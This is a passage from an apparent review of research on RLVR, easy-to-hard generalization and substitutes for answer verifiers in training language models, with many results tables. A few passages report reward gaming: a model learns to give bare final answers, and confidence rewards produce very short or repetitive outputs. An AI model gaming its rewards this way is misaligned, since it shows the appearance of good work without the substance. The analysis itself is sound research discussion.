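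Kordi and colleagues then divided each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Gains were usually largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, training on the easiest bin helped with nearby bins, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the range upward. In some cases, training on a distant bin left the model less accurate than before. This happened in both directions, so models trained on hard questions sometimes got worse at easy ones.

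The pattern varied between datasets. Training on ARC made almost no difference at any distance. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well between bins, but the Llama models mostly didn't.

### Why the two studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues think the main reason is that different questions are hard for people and for models. One ARC question for third-graders asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The answer is that the ball speeds up. This question is in the hardest bin, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can do to a river is in the easiest bin.

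Most correlations between human measures of difficulty and the Rasch scores were below 0.3. The number of reasoning steps correlated with the Rasch scores at 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. A question can also look hard because its official answer is wrong, but Kordi and colleagues found only five such cases in the hardest GSM8K bin, less than 4% of its questions. If many of Hase and colleagues' "hard" questions were easy for models, the difference in difficulty between their training and test questions was smaller than the labels suggest.

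This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure of difficulty and still found strong transfer. The width of the groups probably matters too. With that measure, Hase and colleagues compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, while Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest tenth with the hardest tenth. Their MATH questions all came from level 5, so even the easiest bin counts as hard by the human label.

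The two studies also measured success differently. Kordi and colleagues reported the change from the untrained model. They left out the case where the training and test bins were the same, because the questions would have been identical, so they had no direct ceiling to compare with the gains from easy training. A one-point gain from easy training looks like a failure in their results, but it would be complete transfer if training on hard questions also gained only one point.

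Kordi and colleagues' models had already learned to follow instructions, so they had less to learn from a few examples of the task than Llama-2-70B did. Fine-tuning can also harm such models regardless of how difficult the questions are. On MATH, training on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's accuracy, so the researchers had to use correct solutions written by models instead. Some of the negative results on other datasets may have a similar cause, but this wouldn't explain why those results depend on the difference in difficulty between training and test questions.

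Difficulty for humans determines which problems can be checked, and difficulty for the model affects how much it can learn from those problems, so a developer needs to know both. Neither study used reinforcement learning, which matters because RLVR can use only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, while supervised fine-tuning can use any question that comes with an answer.

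### The problems that teach most under RLVR

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a dataset a developer should choose for GRPO. They had each model attempt every GSM8K training problem five times and ranked the problems by that model's success rate. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy on ordinary GSM8K test questions.

| Training problems | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
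|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10% | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 36.5 |
| Middle 10% | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 | 39.4 |
| Random 10% | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 39.4 |
| Hardest 10% | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 40.3 |

Every model improved most when trained on the hardest problems, but the advantage over the easiest problems varied widely. Training on the easiest problems produced 10% of the gain from the hardest ones for Qwen3-4B and 91% for Llama-3.1-8B.

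The share of useful groups, those with both right and wrong attempts, explains much of this. For Qwen3-4B, only 3.7% of training steps on the easiest problems had such a mix, compared with 34.1% on the hardest. Llama-3.1-8B was weaker at the start, so even its easiest problems gave mixed results in 20.9% of steps. Across models and training sets, the share of steps with mixed results accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains.

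These gains are suspiciously large, however. Qwen3-14B gained 39 points, so it can't have started above 61%. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller and older model, solved 83% of the same kind of question before training in Motwani and colleagues' experiments. Part of the gain may come from presenting answers in the expected form or finishing within the length limit, rather than from better reasoning.

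Pikus and colleagues also claim that only training on the hardest problems improved performance on much harder mathematics. They tested Qwen3-4B on a 15-question exam from the 2025 AIME, with eight attempts at each question. The model solved five questions before training, six after training on the hardest problems, five after training on the easiest and four after training on the middle group. A difference of one question is too small to support a conclusion about transfer.

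*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about hard problems. The researchers gave each model eight attempts at every problem in the MATH training set. A problem was easy if all eight attempts succeeded, hard if none did, and medium otherwise. (One definition in the paper also counts easy problems as medium.) The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, on five math problem sets after GRPO.

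| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |

For the two Qwen models, training on medium problems helped at least as much as training on the whole set, and training on hard problems barely helped. The small advantage of medium problems over the whole set may be noise, since the paper gives two different averages for the 1.5B model trained on the whole set, 37.6% and 36.7%. DeepSeek-Math didn't benefit from any of the training sets.

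These results don't really conflict with those of Pikus and colleagues, because "hard" means different things in the two studies. GSM8K is fairly easy, and on its hardest tenth, about 30% to 55% of the training steps contained both successes and failures, depending on the model. Many of those problems would count as medium here. In both studies, the best problems were those the model solved some of the time.

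The easy group is more relevant to a developer whose verifier covers only easy problems. On OlympiadBench, which has olympiad-level problems that no run trained on, the 7B model improved from 30.1% to 38.1% after training only on problems it had already solved in all eight attempts. Training on all of MATH raised it to 39.4%. The easy problems alone therefore gave about 86% of the gain from the full set, and about 84% for the 1.5B model. This is better transfer than the averages suggest, but the full-MATH result isn't a true ceiling, since measuring one would require training on olympiad problems.

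### What a single hard problem can do

The same researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each group. The starting model scored 64.0% on MATH-500. It scored between 65.0% and 68.6% after training on an easy problem, between 64.6% and 72.0% after a medium one, and between 48.0% and 71.4% after a hard one.

In one harmful case, the model got a geometry problem right by writing only the final answer, 40. GRPO rewarded this, and the model began to answer other problems the same way. Over 58 training steps, its average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Lu and colleagues' small model learned to copy numbers from a table in much the same way. The risk is greater on hard problems, where correct answers are few and a larger share of them can be lucky.

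Some hard problems are hard only because the official answer is wrong. In one, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Each day, four of the pills cost $1.50 each and the other five cost $7 each, so he spends $41 a day and $574 in total. The dataset's answer is 41, so a model that forgets to multiply by 14 is rewarded instead of one that solves the problem correctly.

The researchers made the hard problems useful by reversing them. They hid one of the numbers in the question, supplied the original answer and asked the model for the hidden number. Training on these versions raised the 1.5B model's average to 36.9%, compared with 31.9% for training on the original hard problems. The method needs the correct answer to each hard problem, so it can't extend training to problems without one.

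### More reliable or more capable?

All of these gains could come from making a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is essentially all that current RLVR does. They compared the original models with the RLVR-trained ones on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

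The table shows one of their experiments, which trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level mathematics dataset. The new problems are 821 others from the same dataset. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
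| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

During the first 150 steps, the model became much more reliable on both the training problems and the new ones, and lost little coverage (the share of problems it can solve at least once). After that, it improved by another 16 points on the training problems but only three on the new ones, and its coverage of the new problems fell by more than four points.

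A more direct comparison used the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of them at least once. A version trained with RLVR solved 19, all among the 23.

With so many attempts, a model could reach some answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 of these problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were five of six for the original model and four of six for the trained one. The overall pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

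They suggest that the model's pretraining both makes RLVR possible and limits it. A language model can write so many texts that random exploration would almost never find a correct solution. Pretraining steers it toward sensible attempts, but RLVR then reinforces only what those attempts already contain. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did raise coverage in their experiments, because those solutions came from outside the model.

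### The case for new abilities

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of training problems can hide real gains. It uses "primacy bias" to mean a model's tendency to keep relying on what it learned early, so that RLVR mostly improves what the model already does well.

They illustrate this with a small image classifier. Some classes were far more common than others in its pretraining set. Reinforcement learning on the common classes reduced its coverage. Training on the rare classes raised coverage at first and then lowered it, as the classifier forgot the common ones.

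For language models, Nguyen and colleagues removed every MATH problem that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct still couldn't solve after RLVR on the full training set, so the hard problems that remained were demanding but learnable. They sorted these remaining problems by the trained model's accuracy, then trained the original model again on only the easy or only the hard ones. A problem that a model solves once in twenty attempts on average has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, which would make it hard in the earlier study. It has only a 4% chance of failing all 64 attempts that Nguyen and colleagues used, so it would normally stay in their hard set.

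The table shows pass@128 in percent. Minerva is another set of quantitative problems, and a second experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Model and training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen, all problems | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen, easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama, none | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
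| Llama, all problems | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama, hard problems | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on hard problems widens coverage and training on easy ones narrows it. The narrowing is clear enough, at least for Qwen, but the widening is at most about one point, and each result comes from a single run. After training on hard problems, Llama's coverage was still below the original model's on two of the three tests. The table is better evidence that hard problems reduce coverage less than easy or mixed ones do.

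The problems that the original Qwen model never solved provide better evidence of new abilities. As training on hard problems continued, the model solved more and more of these, while its overall coverage fell because it was forgetting easier ones. Selecting problems this way favours the trained model somewhat, since the original might have solved a few of them in another set of attempts. But that bias doesn't explain why the number of these problems solved kept rising.

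Their account also helps explain why gains in coverage are small on ordinary mathematics. Four models trained with RLVR changed so little that a linear approximation around the starting model reproduced their predictions almost exactly. The same approximation failed badly for two models after supervised fine-tuning. A model that stays this close to its starting point can easily become more reliable at familiar problems, but it may need much longer training to learn something unfamiliar.

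Other studies have found larger gains on tasks where the starting model was weak and so had little to forget. Nguyen and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), in which longer training increased coverage on synthetic reasoning tasks. The clearest case is Sun, Cao and colleagues' factory puzzles, where the model went from solving none to solving nearly all. This result and Motwani and colleagues' chained questions, where the advantage of training lasted up to 128 attempts, are evidence that RLVR can sometimes add an ability. Yue and colleagues' result describes what usually happened when models were trained on familiar subjects with the methods of early 2025.

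### Problems that the model almost never solves

A loss of coverage matters less when nobody can check the answers. With a verifier, a developer can generate 256 attempts and keep a correct one. Otherwise, the developer may not know which attempt is correct, so the chance that a single answer is right matters much more. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, RLVR raised that chance from 10% to 25% on new problems within 150 steps, and there was room for further improvement because the original model could solve 69% of the problems at least once. A similar improvement on uncheckable problems would be valuable even if the model gained no new ability.

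Training on easier problems is less likely to help with problems that the starting model almost never solves. If RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, this training won't help the model solve them, and a developer would need a better starting model or worked solutions from elsewhere. If RLVR can add abilities, easy problems might still not be enough, because most of the evidence for new abilities comes from training that directly rewarded solving hard problems. When Nguyen and colleagues trained only on easy problems, coverage fell on all three tests. The main exceptions are experiments with nested string functions and chained school questions, where the longer, unrewarded problems only combined familiar steps.

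## Extending the training signal past the last checkable problem

In most of the experiments so far, the model either earned rewards on the hard problems based on their true answers or earned no rewards on them at all. But a developer often has plenty of hard questions even when nobody has the answers, and can train on them if something else replaces the verifier. Researchers have tried graders trained on easier problems, the model's own answers to slightly harder problems, and agreement among its attempts. All of these substitutes make mistakes, so the results depend heavily on whether training weakens or amplifies the effect of those mistakes.

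### A grader trained on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues, who withheld the solutions to levels 4 and 5 of MATH, used a second model to grade solutions line by line. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune one model, the generator, on worked solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3.
2. Train another model, the grader, to predict whether each line of a solution is correct, using labelled solutions to the same easy problems.
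3. Have the generator write many solutions to a level 4 or 5 problem and have the grader score them. A solution's score is the product of its lines' probabilities of being correct, so one bad line can sink it.
4. Add up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer, and choose the answer with the highest total. Alternatively, use the scores as rewards for further training.

People labelled the lines in one version of the experiment. In the other, a program estimated the labels from final answers, so a developer with an exact verifier for the easy problems doesn't need human graders.

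In one level 5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to go down a hallway. The robot covers 400 metres an hour, and 90 seconds is a fortieth of an hour, so the hallway is 10 metres long. Only 99 of the generator's solutions gave that answer, while 139 gave 36 metres because they divided 90 by 2.5 without converting the units. A plain vote would have chosen 36 metres. When the votes were weighted by the grader's scores, 10 metres won with a total of 23.7, against 11.3 for 36 metres.

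Weighted voting generally beat plain voting, with a larger advantage on hard problems than on easy ones. Sun and colleagues report that a generator with 34 billion parameters reached 52.5% on MATH-500 with 1,024 solutions to each problem. They also tried programming, using a grader that judged whole programs and was trained only on introductory problems. On 300 harder problems like those used in job interviews, the generator solved 10 with a single attempt at each. With 16 attempts at each, it produced at least one correct program for 55 problems, and the grader picked a correct one for 32.

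Judging may transfer better than solving because a model can judge a solution one line at a time, and many lines in a hard solution involve the same kinds of steps as easy ones, such as converting a unit or expanding a bracket. To solve a hard problem, the model has to find every step, including the idea that makes the others possible. The results by subject loosely fit this explanation. The grader transferred best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability, where a wrong argument often contains no single line that looks wrong.

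The grader is still a weak verifier. On tests with equal numbers of right and wrong examples, it judged 80% of lines correctly but only 64% of whole solutions. Training it on final answers as well raised its accuracy on whole solutions to 74%. That is good enough to help choose among hundreds of solutions, but the grader can't help if none of them is right. For many level 5 problems, the generator found no correct solution in a large number of attempts.

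Using the scores as rewards gave much less impressive results. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy on level 4 and 5 problems.

| Training | Human line labels | Automatic line labels |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions to easy problems | 12.2 | 14.9 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Or on all problems, with easy answers and the grader | 14.9 | 16.0 |
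| Or on all problems, with all the true answers | 10.7 | 13.4 |

These percentages imply a test of 262 hard problems, so the grader's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning on easy problems is two problems in each column. That advantage may not come from training on the hard questions, because the grader also scored solutions to the easy ones. Sun and colleagues chose when to stop training by accuracy on a validation set drawn from all difficulty levels, so some hard answers influenced the result.

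The last row should be the upper limit, but it is below the starting point. Direct training on level 5 similarly hurt Parashar and colleagues' model. Another algorithm, which learns from pairs of better and worse solutions, reached 16.0% accuracy with easy questions alone but 10.7% with hard questions and the grader. The grader's mistakes can't fully explain the drop, since accuracy was only 12.2% when the hard questions came with their true answers. The experiment gives good evidence that a grader can rank solutions to problems harder than those it learned on, but little evidence that training against its scores adds much.

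### Graders for proofs

A proof has no final number for a program to compare with a stored answer, and a model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader lists the faults it finds in a proof, then gives a score s′, and its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score.

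Under this reward, a grader that gives a flawed proof the right low score receives full reward even if the flaw it describes does not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, also on expert scores, to judge whether the flaws the first grader described were real and justified its score. After they added this judgment to the first grader's reward, the average quality of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second grader. The first grader's accuracy in predicting expert scores stayed the same.

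The model that writes the proofs also has to assess them. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate grader could easily find a flaw. So the reward pays for honesty too:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment

A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect scores 0. If it admits the proof is worthless and explains why, it scores 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment scores 1, so the model does best by finding and fixing the flaws before it finishes.

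As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and expert scoring took longer. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. It runs the grader many times on each proof and uses the second grader to check every criticism. A proof gets a low score if enough of the analyses giving it that score pass the check. It gets a 1 if no analysis finds a real flaw. The procedure sets unclear cases aside.

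A grader that usually misses an error can still catch it if it analyzes the answer many times. If each analysis has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw, and the analyses are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 64 will find it. If each has a 1% chance, this falls to 47%. If the flaw depends on something the grader doesn't understand, the chance may be zero each time, and then more analyses only make a wrong verdict look more certain.

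The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs. The model used a lot of computation on each problem. It started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, then refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it could usually identify the real gaps in its proof.

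Shao and colleagues succeeded in practice at training without an exact verifier, but their work stays within what human experts can judge. Experts scored olympiad-level proofs from the start, so the grader did not learn only from easy ones. When automatic labels later took over, experts could still check them, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with the experts' judgements. Nobody could make that comparison for proofs that experts couldn't score.

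Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, applied the idea of a learned grader on a much smaller scale. They used 200 mathematics problems with answers to train a half-billion-parameter model to judge solutions. They then used the judge's confidence to select 2,911 solutions from the model's attempts at 100,000 problems without answers. Fine-tuning on these and the original 200 gave an accuracy of 30.1%, compared with 26.6% for the 200 alone and 30.6% for 3,000 problems with answers, so it achieved about 88% of the gain from the larger labelled set. The method used more than 200 labels in total, because another 500 problems with answers were needed to decide when to stop training. The unlabelled problems came from the same collection as the labelled ones, so the experiment measures savings in labels and doesn't test transfer to harder problems.

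### Training on the model's own answers

If a model can solve problems slightly harder than those it trained on, its answers to them can become the next training set. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, did this mostly with a tiny model of 14 million parameters that they trained from scratch. For addition, the loop works like this:

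1. Train the model on 2 million sums with correct answers, using numbers of up to ten digits.
2. Generate 50,000 sums with numbers one digit longer and have the model answer them.
3. Discard suspicious answers, without looking at the correct ones.
4. Train on the old and new sums together, treating the model's remaining answers as correct.
5. Add another digit and return to step 2.

This is supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and the model sees no correct answers after the first step. The paper's headline result is a move from 10-digit to 100-digit addition, but its detailed runs differ slightly. In ordinary notation, the model started with ten digits and after 60 rounds was still more than 98% accurate on numbers of up to 70 digits. The run that passed 100 digits started with up to 16 and used reversed numbers, so 85,513 + 68,719 = 154,232 became 31558 + 91786 = 232451.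 Reversing the numbers makes addition easier for a language model because each new digit depends only on two digits and a carry, whereas in ordinary notation the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of both numbers.

The backward version needed no filter, but the model in ordinary notation began to fail after a few rounds without one. Many of its wrong answers were missing digits, so Lee and colleagues discarded any answer noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch, which was enough to keep the loop going.

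For multiplication, they also trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four copies gave it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the copies were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. The copies rarely gave the same wrong answer. With both filters, a model that had started with five-digit numbers became nearly perfect at multiplying nine-digit ones. Without filters, it got only 13.7% of six-digit products right after seven rounds.

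Lee and colleagues also tested mazes, where a program can check whether a path is valid. Keeping only the answers that three models agreed on was about as effective as keeping only those that passed the program's check. The models had seen correct paths of up to nine moves and learned to find paths of up to 30.

### How small errors build up

Every wrong answer that gets through the filter becomes a wrong label in the next round. A simple model shows how much this can matter. Let e_r be the share of wrong answers in round r. Suppose that the extra digit causes a share f of new errors, and that each wrong label in the previous round leads to a wrong answers in this one:

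e_r = a · e_(r−1) + f

Going from 10 to 100 digits takes 90 rounds. The table assumes no errors at the start and an f of just 0.1%, or one new error in a thousand sums.

| Errors carried over (a) | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 90 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| 1.2 | 2.6% | 18.7% | Collapse |

When a is below 1, the error rate settles at f/(1 − a), and the loop can continue indefinitely. When a is 1, errors accumulate steadily. When a is 1.2, the same small rate of new errors makes most answers wrong by round 26. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche and saw it in their unfiltered runs on the harder tasks.

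A filter works by lowering a. In the multiplication example, agreement cut the share of wrong labels from 69% to 6.7%, a roughly tenfold reduction. If a filter removed nine tenths of the wrong labels in every round, a would fall from 1.2 to 0.12, and the error rate would settle at about 0.11%. An imperfect filter can therefore work, as long as it removes errors faster than training multiplies them.

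How much harm a wrong label does depends on the kind of mistake. Lee and colleagues added wrong labels on purpose and found that random numbers did less harm than realistic mistakes, such as missing digits near the end of an answer, because a model can learn to drop digits but has no pattern to learn from random numbers. A model that had completed 20 rounds of training also tolerated many more wrong labels than one that had completed five. It still memorised its old mistakes and got worse at those sums, but it did not generalise from them and continued to improve on longer sums.

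The loop also needs problems that are only slightly harder than the last ones. A developer can easily make addition problems slightly harder by adding one digit, but nobody knows how to generate competition mathematics problems that are exactly one small step harder. The size of the step mattered even in arithmetic. The multiplication runs had to lengthen one number at a time, and Lee and colleagues note that the loop isn't feasible if the model has to write products without intermediate steps, because it then can't solve even slightly longer problems. They sped up some runs by adding several digits at once, but chose how many by measuring accuracy against the true answers.

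In the block-by-block method of Rajaraman and colleagues, a verifier confirms each block, so errors can't accumulate. The self-training loop doesn't need a verifier, but without one, errors can accumulate.

### Agreement and confidence as rewards

Agreement can also serve directly as a reward. The model writes a group of attempts at a problem, the most common answer counts as correct, and training reinforces the attempts that gave it. Other methods reward the attempts in which the model is most confident, as measured by the probabilities it gives to its own words. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares majority voting with four measures of confidence and finds that all five mainly raise the probability of answers the model already tended to give.

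For majority voting, the mathematics is short. Let p be the probability that an attempt gives the most common answer, and let β be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the previous model. The best response to the reward changes p to

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The odds of the most common answer are therefore multiplied by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training moves only part of the way at each update. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that the model still ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, provided that this answer remains the most common and each update raises its probability.

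The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is right. On the robot problem, a majority reward would have trained the model to answer 36 metres every time. The method helps on problems where the right answer is already the most common one but the model doesn't give it reliably. It can help even when most attempts are wrong. In the multiplication experiment, 31% accuracy was enough because the copies seldom made the same mistake. A shared misunderstanding, such as ignoring the units, is much more dangerous.

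He, Zuo and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 MATH problems separately, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model's most likely answer more likely, whether it was right or wrong. The answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

On about 17,000 competition problems, training with majority voting as the reward at first did as well as training with the true answers, or better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Tuning the settings only delayed the decline, and the most stable run still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The confidence rewards also failed. Rewarding the probability of the whole text led to very short answers, because every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

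With 32 or 128 training problems, the model settled on its answers without collapsing, but with 512 or more it collapsed. He, Zuo and colleagues think a small set changes the model only locally. Because small sets avoided collapse, the method is suitable for training on the test questions themselves, which requires no answers. When the model trained on 40 contest problems, its accuracy on them rose and stayed up, and its accuracy on another contest also improved.

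In another experiment, the model trained on 32 problems chosen because its most common answer was wrong on nearly all of them. Training reinforced those wrong answers, yet the model's accuracy on two other contests rose. It can't have learned correct answers from this set, so it must have learned something more general, such as committing to its preferred answer or presenting it properly. An early improvement on hard test problems therefore doesn't show that the rewards on the training problems were right.

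A developer without answers would also have trouble knowing when to stop training, because the reward rises throughout, even as its accuracy falls. He, Zuo and colleagues propose measuring how many training steps a model lasts before the accuracy of its rewards drops below 1%, and they found that models that last longer also gain more from ordinary RLVR. They say the measure needs no true answers, but they define reward accuracy by comparison with rewards based on the true answers.

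These methods are probably least reliable on the hardest problems, where developers most need them, because the most common answer is more often wrong there and sharpening then does harm. He, Zuo and colleagues see more promise in rewards based on checking a solution rather than on how strongly the model favors it. In a small test, they had Qwen3 models check their own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80%. The base version succeeded with one wording of the checking prompt and failed with another. Since a program can check Countdown perfectly, the test shows only that a model's own checks can be good enough when checking is easy.

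### When the answer exists but is awkward to compare

Some work on "hard-to-verify" problems instead concerns questions whose correct answer is known but hard for a program to recognise, because the model may write a list in another order or express a formula another way. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of marking such answers. The best rule-based verifier tested accepted no wrong answers but only 68% of the right ones. A reward model, of the general type that developers use for conversation, accepted 92% of the right answers at a lenient setting, but also 46% of the wrong ones.

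HERO uses the verifier to set the range of the reward and the reward model to set the exact value within it. With a typical setting, solutions that the verifier rejects receive between −0.05 and 0.05, and those it accepts receive between 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model can therefore never lift a rejected solution above an accepted one. When every attempt in a group fails, the reward model's scores still create differences between the attempts, so GRPO gets a signal from problems that would otherwise provide none. That signal comes entirely from the reward model, so its mistakes carry over into training. HERO also increases the weight of problems on which the reward model's scores vary most, to as much as twice the normal weight.

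Tao and colleagues trained models on 2,000 problems with answers that are easy to compare, 2,000 with answers that are hard to compare, or 1,000 of each. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on two test sets with hard-to-compare answers. A language model marked the responses against the reference answers.

| Model and training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
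| Qwen3-4B, easy to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B, easy to verify | 28.7 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, hard to verify | 30.9 | 27.8 | 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B, mixed | 30.1 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Before this training, Qwen3-4B scored 47.1% and OctoThinker-8B scored 27.0%. With HERO, Qwen3-4B gained about twice as much from training on easy-to-verify problems as from training on hard-to-verify ones. OctoThinker-8B gained only 74% as much from the easy-to-verify problems as from the hard-to-verify ones. One of the two test sets has only 250 problems, with one attempt at each, so differences of a few points may be noise. Qwen3-4B's 14-point difference on that set is too large to be sampling noise alone, but it comes from a single pair of training runs.

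The Qwen result makes sense if the two kinds of problem teach similar mathematics and differ mainly in how often the verifier is wrong. In that case, a developer does better with accurate rewards, as Hase and colleagues found when they added wrong labels to exam questions. The result is weak evidence about problems that are harder to solve, and no evidence about problems without known answers, since the verifier compares every solution in HERO's training with a reference answer.

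*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) removes the verifier but keeps the reference answer. After the model has written its reasoning, the method replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it. The reward is the average probability of the words in the reference answer, minus the same average without any reasoning. The method therefore rewards reasoning that makes the right answer more likely, even if the model would have worded the answer differently. Yu and colleagues use the average because multiplying the probabilities would exaggerate small differences. If a three-word answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. On four sets of general questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 56.1% after this training and 54.7% after RLVR with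 a rule-based verifier.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use a similar reward, the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, and also train the model to reproduce the reference answer after its own reasoning. Their method, JEPO, can learn from long answers such as proofs, and it made the reference proofs in a test set more probable than supervised fine-tuning did. The paper calls such data "unverifiable" because no reasonably simple program can check a new proof against the reference, but someone has already written a correct proof for every training problem. Neither method can produce a reward for a research question that nobody has answered, because there is no reference answer to score.

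## From checkable subjects to open-ended work

When a teacher asks a language model for help with a science project, there is no reference answer. The hard-to-verify problems in the HERO experiments had known solutions, but many different replies would satisfy this request, and people would disagree about which was best. Developers usually train models for such requests with a reward model. If training on mathematics or code also improved these replies, developers could use exact checks for more of their training.

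Ordinary mathematics and chat training runs differ in both their prompts and their reward, so comparing them can't show which of those differences matters. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varies the prompts and the reward separately.

### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Their main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, meaning one that has gone through pretraining but not the later training that turns it into an assistant. Every run used the same algorithm, 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of training. The prompts came from three sources:

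- competition problems from MATH, such as finding the probability that a four-digit number made from 2, 3, 5 and 7 is odd
- web questions, mostly in science and engineering, such as how much work friction does on a mass that someone drags for 10 metres
- chat prompts, such as the teacher's request or a question about affordable places to stay in Hong Kong

The verifier is a program for mathematics problems and a small language model for web questions. The reward model never sees a reference answer.

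The table shows the results in percent. The AIME score is the average over the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure the quality of open-ended replies.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
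| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
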